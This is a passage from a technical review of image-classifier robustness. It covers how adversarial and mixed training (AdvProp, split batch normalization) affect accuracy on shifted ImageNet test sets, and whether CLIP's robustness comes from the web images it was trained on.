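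ARES-Bench also extends the earlier results on corruptions to larger networks. Adversarial training worsened mCE from 76.7 to 84.7 for ResNet-50 and from 44.6 to 59.3 for ConvNeXt-L. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L's mCE is still 10 points better than that of a normally trained ResNet-152 with equal validation accuracy.

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) supports the same reading with networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned for other tasks. It reports that accuracy under attack is closely related to accuracy on synthetic corruptions, but adds little or nothing to a prediction of accuracy on natural shifts once ordinary accuracy is known.

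### Whether shape or frequency explains the pattern

The gain on renditions may arise because adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes, as the frequency experiments on CIFAR-10 suggested. A cartoon or woodcut keeps an animal's outline but changes its surface.

Two results from ARES-Bench fit this account. On Stylized-ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 13.2%, compared with 7.4% for the vanilla ResNet-50 and 2.8% for VGG-13. Liu and colleagues also passed images through a filter that keeps only low frequencies, and gradually widened it until the network classified the image correctly. Adversarially trained networks needed less fine detail than vanilla ones.

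Gavrikov and Keuper examined whether networks that rely more on shape do better on many kinds of robustness test. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that used no extra training data and differed only in how they were trained, with methods including augmentation, stylized images, adversarial training at increasing radii, and modern recipes. Earlier studies had compared different architectures, and differences between architectures can themselves produce a correlation between shape reliance and robustness. Many of the reported correlations disappeared when the architecture stayed the same.

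They measured three properties:

- Shape bias is the shape share that Geirhos's team measured on pictures such as the cat with elephant skin.
- Frequency bias is accuracy on images that contain only low or only high frequencies, divided by accuracy on clean images. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged it over four filter settings.
- The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. People use a band about one octave wide, and networks use a wider one.

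They then calculated each property's rank correlation with performance on four groups of tests: ordinary images, corrupted or difficult images, changes of style, and adversarial attacks. None of the three properties predicted performance on all four.

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary images. Only networks that relied heavily on texture did clearly better on ImageNet-A, but relying heavily on texture was not enough. The network with the strongest texture bias made 13% of its decisions by shape and scored 10.4% worse on ImageNet-A than the best network, which made 17% of its decisions by shape.

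Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. Among them, other scores rose and then fell as shape bias increased, which suggests that some shift towards shape helps but too much hurts. Gavrikov and Keuper were also surprised to find that reliance on high frequencies correlated with better generalisation, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that networks should ignore fine detail.

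Reliance on shape therefore remains a plausible reason for the gain on renditions, but it does not improve accuracy in general. Photographs in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet have normal textures, and a network that ignores them loses useful information. No one has isolated the cause of the gain on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues leave open why resistance to small perturbations helps there, and suggest training the same architecture with different methods to find out.

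### Attacks on shifted images

People who use adversarial training to protect a network need to know whether the protection holds on unfamiliar images, as well as whether the training improves accuracy on unattacked ones. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this protection for 706 adversarially robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It measured accuracy under attack, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has perturbed them.

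They changed the test in two ways. First, they attacked shifted images with the kind of attack used in training. For ImageNet, these images came from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and the 15 corruptions at five severities. The average over the four natural sets and the average over the corruptions each count for half of the score. Second, they kept the ordinary test images but used six attacks not used in training, such as larger radii, colour changes and small pixel shifts.

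On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 27 points on shifted images and 22 points under unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, both drops averaged 18 points for networks trained against pixel-wise attacks. Fog and contrast caused larger drops on CIFAR-10, of 30 and 32 points, so they reduce accuracy under attack as well as ordinary accuracy.

Part of the ImageNet drop has little to do with attacks. A network's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its accuracy without one, and adversarially trained networks do badly on some of these sets even when they aren't attacked. In ARES-Bench, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 averages only 26% accuracy over the four natural sets before any attack, and ConvNeXt-L averages 39%.

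Li and colleagues also found that more robust models lose more percentage points under shift. The best model in their CIFAR-10 comparison dropped from 70.7% under the usual attack to 40.1% on average under the two kinds of shift, and the weakest dropped from 43.3% to 25.0%. They read this as diminishing returns. But the two models lost almost the same share of their starting scores, 43% and 42%, so a model that is better under the usual attack keeps about the same relative advantage.

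Accuracy under attack on shifted images rises nearly linearly with accuracy under attack on ordinary images, and accuracy without attack follows a similar trend. An earlier benchmark found this relationship for 39 models and three CIFAR-10 shifts, which Li and colleagues consider too narrow a basis for predictions. They estimate from their own trend that existing methods could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet images.

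Individual models can still depart from the trend. One CIFAR-10 model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd to 57th place in the overall ranking. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it resisted unfamiliar attacks unusually well. Extra training data, augmentation and larger networks brought little or no improvement beyond the trend, while a few variants of adversarial training showed some promise. Resistance to the perturbations used in training, which have a fixed size limit, was also a poor predictor of resistance to attacks that recolour or bend an image.

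## Mixed training on clean and adversarial images

Mixed training, unlike adversarial-only training, shows the network a batch of clean images together with adversarial versions of the same images. Researchers first used it to defend networks against attacks. Later work uses it mainly as data augmentation, to improve accuracy on unattacked images.

### The mixed loss

Mixed training adds the ordinary loss to the min-max objective of adversarial-only training:

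minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ α × L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) × maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The number α sets the weight of the clean images. With α = 1 the formula becomes vanilla training, and with α = 0 it becomes adversarial-only training. Most studies use 0.5, which gives both kinds of image equal weight. The search for δ is unchanged.

In mixed training, the clean images are meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the adversarial ones to discourage the network from relying on details that an attacker could change. In early attempts on ImageNet, the resulting networks were less accurate on clean images than networks trained only on clean images, and easier to attack than networks trained only on adversarial images.

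### Why clean images weakened the defence

Xie and Yuille (2019), who also worked on AdvProp, investigated the weaker defence in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained several ResNet-152 networks at a radius of 16/255, with 30 attack steps per image. They then attacked each network with 2,000 steps, aiming to make it predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Dashes mark scores they did not report.

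| Training | Normalization | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | One set of statistics | 78.9 | – |
| Adversarial-only | One set | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Mixed | Shared by clean and adversarial images | – | 20.9 |
| Mixed | Separate, tested with the adversarial set | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Mixed | Separate, tested with the clean set | 79.3 | – |
| Mixed | Group normalization | 67.5 | 39.0 |

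Adding clean images to adversarial training nearly halved accuracy under attack. When Xie and Yuille cut the attack steps in training from 30 to 5, the mixed network's accuracy under the 2,000-step attack fell to about zero, while the adversarial-only network's fell by 3.3 points.

They blamed the batch normalization layers. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial images. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. After the layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the clean images have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the adversarial images have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to produce. In the ResNet-152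 with separate statistics, the adversarial images did have larger means and variances than the clean ones.

Separate batch normalization restored accuracy under attack to 38.3%, and group normalization restored it to 39.0%. Group normalization computes its statistics within each image, so it cannot mix clean and adversarial images.

Shared batch normalization does not always fail. Xie and Yuille found that a mixed network with shared statistics also withstood strong attacks at a radius of 8/255, and they cite similar results on small datasets. AdvProp uses radii of 4/255 or less for most of its experiments, so sharing statistics should be less of a problem there.

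Their last experiment on normalization suggests why training on adversarial images might help with clean ones. They took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs (passes through the training images). Accuracy on clean images rose from 62.3% to about 73%, so the filters learned from adversarial images work fairly well on clean ones. When they did the reverse, keeping the filters learned from clean images and retraining the normalization layers on adversarial ones, accuracy under attack was 0%.

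### How AdvProp trains a network

AdvProp gives every batch normalization layer in the network a second copy. The main layers handle clean images, and the auxiliary layers handle adversarial images. Each copy has its own mean and variance and its own learned scale and offset. Clean and adversarial images share all the other parameters, including the filters. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images, with the usual augmentation.
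2. Attack the network with PGD to make an adversarial version of each image, running the network with its auxiliary layers during the attack.
3. Run the clean batch through the network with the main layers and compute the loss.
4. Run the adversarial batch through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the parameters to lower the sum.

After training, Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary layers and use the main ones for every test image, whether ordinary, foggy or repainted. On EfficientNet-B7, the auxiliary layers add only 0.5% more parameters during training.

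A defender can't make this choice so easily because, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out, incoming images aren't labeled as clean or adversarial. AdvProp avoids the problem because it aims for accuracy on images that nobody has attacked, but a network with only the main layers is probably easy to attack. In an experiment on CIFAR-10's small images, a network with the same separate layers for clean and adversarial images scored 94.9% on clean images and 0.1% under a strong attack when tested with its clean layers.

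Before AdvProp, Xie and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then on clean images for the remaining epochs. EfficientNet-B3 reached about 81.5% accuracy this way, up from 78.2% with adversarial images alone but still slightly below the 81.7% it reached with clean images alone. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above its 84.5% with clean images alone. Xie and colleagues suspected that the second stage overwrote some of what the network had learned in the first, so they combined the two stages in AdvProp.

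### Results on EfficientNet

The AdvProp paper's "adversarial training" baseline is mixed training with shared batch normalization, which can mislead readers. The paper names adversarial-only training after Madry, a researcher who developed it. The "adversarially trained" EfficientNet-B7 that reached 85.1% accuracy, above the vanilla 84.5%, had therefore also trained on clean images. Adversarial-only training made B7 much less accurate than vanilla training did.

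The table shows validation accuracy at the best of the four radii and the scores on three shifted sets. "Shared" and "separate" refer to the batch normalization.

| Network | Training | Validation accuracy (%) | mCE | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | Vanilla | 77.3 | 70.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| B0 | AdvProp (separate) | 77.6 | 66.2 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| B3 | Vanilla | 81.7 | 62.9 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
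| B3 | AdvProp (separate) | 81.9 | 57.8 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| B5 | Vanilla | 83.7 | 62.3 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
| B5 | AdvProp (separate) | 84.3 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 24.4 |
| B7 | Vanilla | 84.5 | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| B7 | Mixed (shared) | 85.1 | 56.0 | 40.4 | 25.1 |
| B7 | AdvProp (separate) | 85.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

AdvProp improved every EfficientNet from B0 to B7 on all three shifted sets. On B7, using separate batch normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images adds only 0.1 point of validation accuracy over shared ones, which could easily be chance. But it lowers mCE by 3.1 and raises accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet-A and 1.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. The pattern on B6 is similar, with improvements of 2.2, 3.6 and 1.2. A researcher who judged only by validation accuracy would have concluded that large networks don't need separate batch normalization.

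Separate statistics improve validation accuracy more on smaller networks. At a radius of 4/255, accuracy was 0.9 points higher with separate statistics than with shared ones on B0, and about 0.5 points higher on most networks up to B5. Xie and colleagues think larger networks are better at representing clean and adversarial images in the same way. To test this, they ran the validation images through the auxiliary layers. Compared with the main layers, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on B0 but only 1.9 on B7, so the two sets of layers were more alike in the larger network.

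Larger networks also benefit from stronger attacks in training, but only with separate statistics. Increasing the attack radius from 4/255 to 6/255 raised B7's accuracy from 85.2% to 85.3% with AdvProp and lowered it from 85.1% to 85.0% with shared mixing. These differences are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

AdvProp's benefit does not depend on the details of PGD. Removing the limit on the radius, or the random noise at the start of the attack, left B7 at 85.2% or 85.3%. AdvProp also improved B7 further when combined with AutoAugment. AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points of validation accuracy over basic crops and distortions, AdvProp alone added 0.9, and both together added 1.2. But on B0, AutoAugment alone was the best of the three. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B8, the largest network in the study, from 84.8% to 85.5%, then the highest validation accuracy for a network trained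 without extra data.

### Results on ResNet

Shared mixing did help the larger EfficientNets. On ResNets it lowered validation accuracy at every size:

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla accuracy (%) | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Change with shared mixing (points) | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Change with AdvProp (points) | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

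Earlier papers had reported that mixed training always lowers accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues attribute their different result to a smaller radius (4/255 instead of 16/255) and to network size. These factors don't fully explain it, since even ResNet-200 lost accuracy at 4/255. The architecture evidently matters too, but they leave open why.

### How much of the gain is ordinary accuracy

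AdvProp raises validation accuracy, so some of its gain on the shifted sets would have come with any improvement of that size. Xie and colleagues did not separate that part from the rest. The estimate below is simple arithmetic on their published scores and does not appear in their paper. It uses the vanilla B5 and B7 to calculate how much results on the shifted sets normally improve with each extra point of validation accuracy.

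| | mCE | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla B5 (83.7% validation accuracy) | 62.3 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
| Vanilla B7 (84.5%) | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| Change per point of validation accuracy | −3.6 | +10.4 | +1.3 |
| Expected for a vanilla network at 85.2% | 56.9 | 45.0 | 22.7 |
| AdvProp B7 (85.2%) | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |
| Share of AdvProp's gain that the trend predicts | 39% | 104% | 18% |

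B7 is 0.8 points more accurate than B5 on the validation set and 8.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-A, or 10.4 points for each point of validation accuracy. AdvProp added 0.7 points of validation accuracy, so this trend predicts a gain of about 7.3 points on ImageNet-A, and the actual gain was 7.0. The ImageNet-A result looks like the most impressive of the three, but it is about what we would expect from the higher validation accuracy. This fits the steep rise in ImageNet-A accuracy among models more accurate than a ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, the corresponding trends predict well under half of AdvProp's gain.

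By the same trend line, a vanilla network at 85.1% should score about 43.9% on ImageNet-A, but the B7 with shared mixing scored 40.4%, 3.5 points lower. Separate statistics brought the network back up to the line but not above it.

A line through two networks is a weak baseline, especially when their accuracies differ by only 0.8 points and the prediction lies outside that range. Rounding alone could change the gap by 0.1 in either direction. The predictions also depend on the pair of networks chosen. With vanilla B4 and B7, the trend predicts 0.6 points of the mCE gain, 5.3 of the 7.0 points gained on ImageNet-A and 0.7 of the 4.8 gained on Stylized-ImageNet. With B6 and B7, it predicts 2.8, 7.5 and 2.1. For all three pairs, the trend predicts most of the ImageNet-A gain and less than half of the other two gains.

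Image size is a more serious problem. Xie and colleagues tested every network on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide, which puts the larger EfficientNets at a disadvantage. This may be why vanilla B5 has a worse mCE than vanilla B4 (62.3 against 60.7). The small images also make the vanilla trend on those two sets too flat, so the estimate overstates AdvProp's benefit. They don't affect the measured gap between vanilla B7 and AdvProp B7, because each test used the same image size for both networks.

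ResNets normally take images of one size, so they allow a cleaner check. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, re-implemented AdvProp on a ResNet-50 and also tested vanilla ResNets of three sizes:

| Network | Validation accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, vanilla | 76.2 | 58.5 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-101, vanilla | 77.8 | 54.7 | 40.1 | 9.1 |
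| ResNet-152, vanilla | 78.3 | 52.3 | 40.5 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp with five attack steps | 77.0 | 52.0 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp with one attack step | 77.5 | 54.3 | 39.5 | 8.6 |

They label the ImageNet-C column mCE, but an ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 75 to 77. Their figures are probably plain average errors and are not comparable with those for EfficientNet.

The ResNet-50 trained with five-step AdvProp beats the vanilla ResNet-152 on both ImageNet-R and Stylized-ImageNet and matches it on ImageNet-C, although its validation accuracy is 1.3 points lower, so validation accuracy can't explain these results. The one-step version scores higher than the five-step version on the validation set but lower on all three shifted sets, so choosing the attack by validation accuracy would have selected the less robust network. Validation accuracy does account for the one-step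 network's gain on ImageNet-R. Linear interpolation between the vanilla ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 predicts a score of 39.4% for a network with 77.5% validation accuracy, and the one-step network scores 39.5%.

Taori and colleagues tested a network trained with AdvProp that got 57.8% on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has higher effective robustness, but the AdvProp network's accuracy on ImageNet-R is 11 points higher because it is much more accurate in general.

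### Whether separate statistics are necessary

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AdvProp and adversarial-only training performed almost equally well. Kireev and colleagues also tried mixed training with shared batch normalization, in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the images in each batch were adversarial. The 75% version did about as well as adversarial-only training, and the other two did worse. They concluded that mixing does not improve performance on corrupted images, and that adversarial-only training is simpler and takes up to a third less computation.

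This conclusion is fair for CIFAR-10 but may not hold for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the best radii are small, and Xie and Yuille had also found that shared statistics work under these conditions. The main comparison by Kireev and colleagues does not include AdvProp on ImageNet-100. Even on CIFAR-10, AdvProp was more accurate on clean images (94.7% against 93.3%), so someone who expects mostly clean images and a few damaged ones would still choose it.

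Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) applied the same design to ordinary augmentation in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* Their auxiliary layers handled images with strong random distortions (RandAugment), and the main layers handled the rest. Giving the main layers unaltered images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, even though these look most like the test images, probably because the network overfitted to images that never varied. With mild augmentation in the main layers, such as cropping and blanking out a square, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.3%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 improved from 77.6% to 77.9%.

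Separate layers improved the mCE on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C from 70.8 to 69.2, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 images they raised the average error from 15.9% to 19.1% for a small network and from 13.2% to 17.1% for a larger one. The main layers were more sensitive to fine-grained noise because they had never processed the strongly distorted images. Averaging the predictions from the main and auxiliary layers removed most of the added error on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it added another 0.2 points of accuracy and cut the mCE by a further 2.4, but required running the network twice.

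AdvProp might gain from the same trick. Xie and colleagues report scores from the auxiliary layers only for validation images, where the main layers are better. The auxiliary layers could be better on noisy images.

### Statistics or scale and offset

Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of a separate batch normalization layer to its stored mean and variance, but three later studies suggest that it comes from the learned scale and offset.

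On CIFAR-10, Merchant and colleagues tested whether separate batch normalization means and variances help without a separate scale and offset. Accuracy was 96.1% when mildly and strongly augmented images shared one layer, 96.1% when only the means and variances were separate, and 96.3% when the layers were fully separate. The 0.2-point gain is small, but each figure is an average over ten training runs.

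*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that mixed training does not need separate batch statistics. Giving each kind of image a few parameters of its own, called adapters, was enough.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test, which used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the defence with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The rows for networks with separate parts give results using the adversarial set of those parts.

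| Batch normalization in mixed training | Clean, radius 8/255 (%) | Under AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | Clean, radius 16/255 (%) | Under AutoAttack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Only the statistics separate | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |
| Only scale and offset separate | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Everything separate | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |

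At the smaller radius, using separate statistics or a separate scale and offset restores most of the defence. At the larger radius, a separate scale and offset work as well as fully separate layers, while separate statistics alone recover less than half as much. The failure of shared layers is also easy to miss, because at 8/255 the shared network scored 49.8% under a ten-step PGD attack, close to the 51.3% with separate layers, and its accuracy collapsed only under AutoAttack.

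Another experiment swapped the layers, so that the statistics of the clean images normalised the adversarial images and the other way round. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% without the swap. If the wrong statistics were the main problem, this network should have done badly.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the evidence that clean and adversarial images have very different statistics. Xie and Yuille passed clean images through one scale and offset and adversarial images through another. These scales and offsets affect the values that reach deeper layers, so the images were not the only difference. When both kinds of image passed through the same scale and offset, their statistics were close, and no further apart than those of clean images and images with random noise of the same size. The evidence in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*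 has a similar weakness, because it compares the statistics of two separately trained networks.

They suggest instead that mixed training gives the network two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks, and that each task needs a few parameters of its own. This explains the results with swapped layers better than the original account does, but it explains the success of group normalization less well, because that network had a single scale and offset for both kinds of image and still resisted strong attacks on ImageNet.

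The dispute changes little for someone using AdvProp, because its auxiliary layers separate both parts. It does matter for explaining EfficientNet-B7's gains on the shifted images of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues measured resistance to attacks on CIFAR-10, and the ablation by Merchant and colleagues covers only clean accuracy, so it is still unknown which part of the layer produced those gains.

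### Cutting the cost

AdvProp with five attack steps takes about seven times as much computation as vanilla training: five passes through the network to build the adversarial images, one to train on them and one to train on the clean images. In general, with K attack steps and N training images, an epoch costs

cost = (K + 2) × N

Mei and colleagues developed Fast AdvProp to reduce this computation to the level of vanilla training. They use a single attack step and turn only a fifth of the images into adversarial examples, which brings the computation to (0.2 × 1 + 1) × N, or 1.2 N. They also use the pass that computes the attack to update the network's parameters. Finally, they cut training from 105 epochs to 87 so that the total matches vanilla training.

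Reusing the attack pass produced a network with 88.0% training accuracy on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should be harder. The attack and the training step used the same batch, and batch normalization makes each image's values depend on the others in its batch. The network could exploit this dependence to classify the adversarial images. Shuffling the adversarial images between processors solved the problem and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

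| Network | Training | Validation accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Vanilla | 76.2 | 58.5 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Fast AdvProp | 76.5 | 56.4 | 38.2 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-152 | Vanilla | 78.3 | 52.3 | 40.5 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-152 | Fast AdvProp | 78.6 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 12.4 |

Fast AdvProp keeps only part of the benefit of full AdvProp. On ImageNet-R, it raises ResNet-50 accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 6.0 for full AdvProp, which takes seven times the computation. When full AdvProp is limited to the vanilla training budget, it runs for only 15 epochs and scores 66.8% on the validation set, so the fast version is better when computation is limited. Fast AdvProp can also be combined with other augmentation. With CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, it lowered the ImageNet-C error from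 58.9 to 55.0 and raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 35.2% to 36.5%.

### Mixed training for vision transformers

Vision transformers usually normalize each image on its own, so clean and adversarial images cannot distort each other's statistics, but mixed training still helps these models. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reports that it raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B16, a mid-sized vision transformer, by 1.12 points to 83.76%. The network had one classification token, an extra learned input used to produce the prediction, for clean images and another for adversarial images, and it shared all other parameters. These tokens served as adapters and matched the accuracy of fully separate normalization layers with far fewer extra parameters.

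Averaging the two tokens at test time, with a chosen weight on each, gives a network between the clean and adversarial versions, so a user can trade clean accuracy against resistance to attacks without retraining. On several variants of ImageNet, the ViT-B16 scored on average 4 points higher than one pre-trained with Masked Autoencoders, a method in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. This compares two training methods, so it does not show how much of the gain is effective robustness.

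Pyramid adversarial training, a method by Herrmann and colleagues from 2021, changes the attack itself. It builds each perturbation from several layers, some of which shift whole blocks of pixels while others change single pixels. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) makes this cheaper by learning one perturbation for all training images instead of computing a new one for each. Its loss is again mixed, with a weight λ on the adversarial part:

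loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ × L(θ, x + δ, y)

A single pass through the network updates both the parameters and the shared perturbation. Training took 26.6 hours, compared with 36.5 for the original pyramid method. With a training recipe that gave the vanilla network 72.9% accuracy, the shared perturbation added up to 1.97 percentage points and the original method added 0.62. With a recipe that gave the vanilla network about 79.8%, the shared perturbation added only 0.31 to 0.44 points.

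Comparing against a weak vanilla network therefore exaggerates the benefit of mixed training, as it does for adversarial-only training. The studies of mixed training described here date from 2019 to 2024, so they do not show how much it would help the larger transformers of 2025 and 2026.

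## Web-scale training data and test sets that no longer surprise

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from ImageNet's training images. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. On shifted test sets, it lost much less accuracy than the trend for standard models predicts. Researchers disagree about whether CLIP generalizes better to new kinds of images or its training data already included images like those in the test sets.

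CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, an objective known as a contrastive loss. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a goldfinch" for each class, and CLIP compares them all with the picture:

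predicted class = the class y with the largest cos(image embedding of x, text embedding of "a photo of a y")

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. This is zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the task's labels.

### Why CLIP rose above the trend

CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. Taori and colleagues had tested earlier networks trained with extra data, and these barely rose above the trend on ImageNetV2. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text during training, the use of captions at test time, and the contrastive loss.

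To isolate the effect of text, Fang et al. (2022) traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. This text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the images and their captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images and their class labels. Both models followed the same trend on the shifted test sets, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

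Their other experiments also pointed to the images:

- **Size.** Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that networks trained on part of a dataset stay on the trend line.
- **Captions at test time.** Over a hundred variations of the wording changed CLIP's accuracy a good deal. Some raised effective robustness, but only as much as replacing a share of CLIP's answers with random guesses would have.
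- **Contrastive loss.** Three training methods that apply related objectives to images alone gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.
- **Kind of images.** Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures from a collection called YFCC, without using the text. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions happened to name exactly one ImageNet class. It got 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, and had similar effective robustness.

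The evidence against language as the cause of CLIP's robustness is good, but most of these networks had low accuracy. The best one trained on full Flickr captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the argument relies on the pattern continuing at higher accuracies. The experiments also do not identify which property of the web images matters. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause as an open question.

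### Removing look-alikes from the training data

CLIP's robustness may come from training on web pictures like those in the test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues had raised the same objection to Instagram-trained networks. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so later studies use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. But ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of the validation images, compared with 0.14% for LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches similar to its training data, correctly classifying 35% of those without a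 close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

They then retrained CLIP without the LAION images that were too similar to the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, by cosine similarity between embeddings, and removed every LAION picture that was closer to the test image than that. The remaining web data were thus no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. All the models below also trained on ImageNet's images, with simple captions made from the class names.

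| Training data | Images removed (millions) | Validation (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, without internal duplicates, plus ImageNet | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without look-alikes of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

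Removing the look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on that set by 5.4 points. A standard ImageNet model with the same validation accuracy would score about 14% on it, so CLIP kept a lead of about 30 points. For each of ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the procedure found fewer than 300,000 look-alikes, and removing them changed accuracy by less than 1%. Look-alikes therefore explain a small part of CLIP's lead on drawings and almost none of its lead on ordinary photographs.

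### Removing a whole style

This procedure removes a sketch of a dog if the test set contains a similar one, but it leaves sketches of cats, cars and teapots, from which a model can learn what a sketch looks like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove all renditions from the training data.

They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test-set images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged by texture, counting images with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. They then trained classifiers on some of the labelled LAION images to sort the rest. To keep the resulting datasets clean, they set the confidence threshold for accepting an image so that 98% of the accepted validation images were classified correctly.

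By this strict rule, at least 7.9% of the LAION images, about 16 million, are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The dataset from the earlier study still contained at least 6.4% renditions after the look-alikes of six test sets were removed. Those renditions number about 12 million, nine times as many images as ImageNet's whole training set. The high score on sketches in that study is therefore poor evidence that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen.

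In the new study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural did markedly worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that a significant portion of CLIP's performance comes from training examples in the tested style, and that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation to new styles. Training on one style still helped somewhat with the other.

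The test sets are also mixed. By the same criterion, at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R belong to the opposite category, so some of the score comes from fairly ordinary pictures.

### Which accuracy to use as the baseline

The baseline for effective robustness has so far been accuracy on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this favours models trained on other data.

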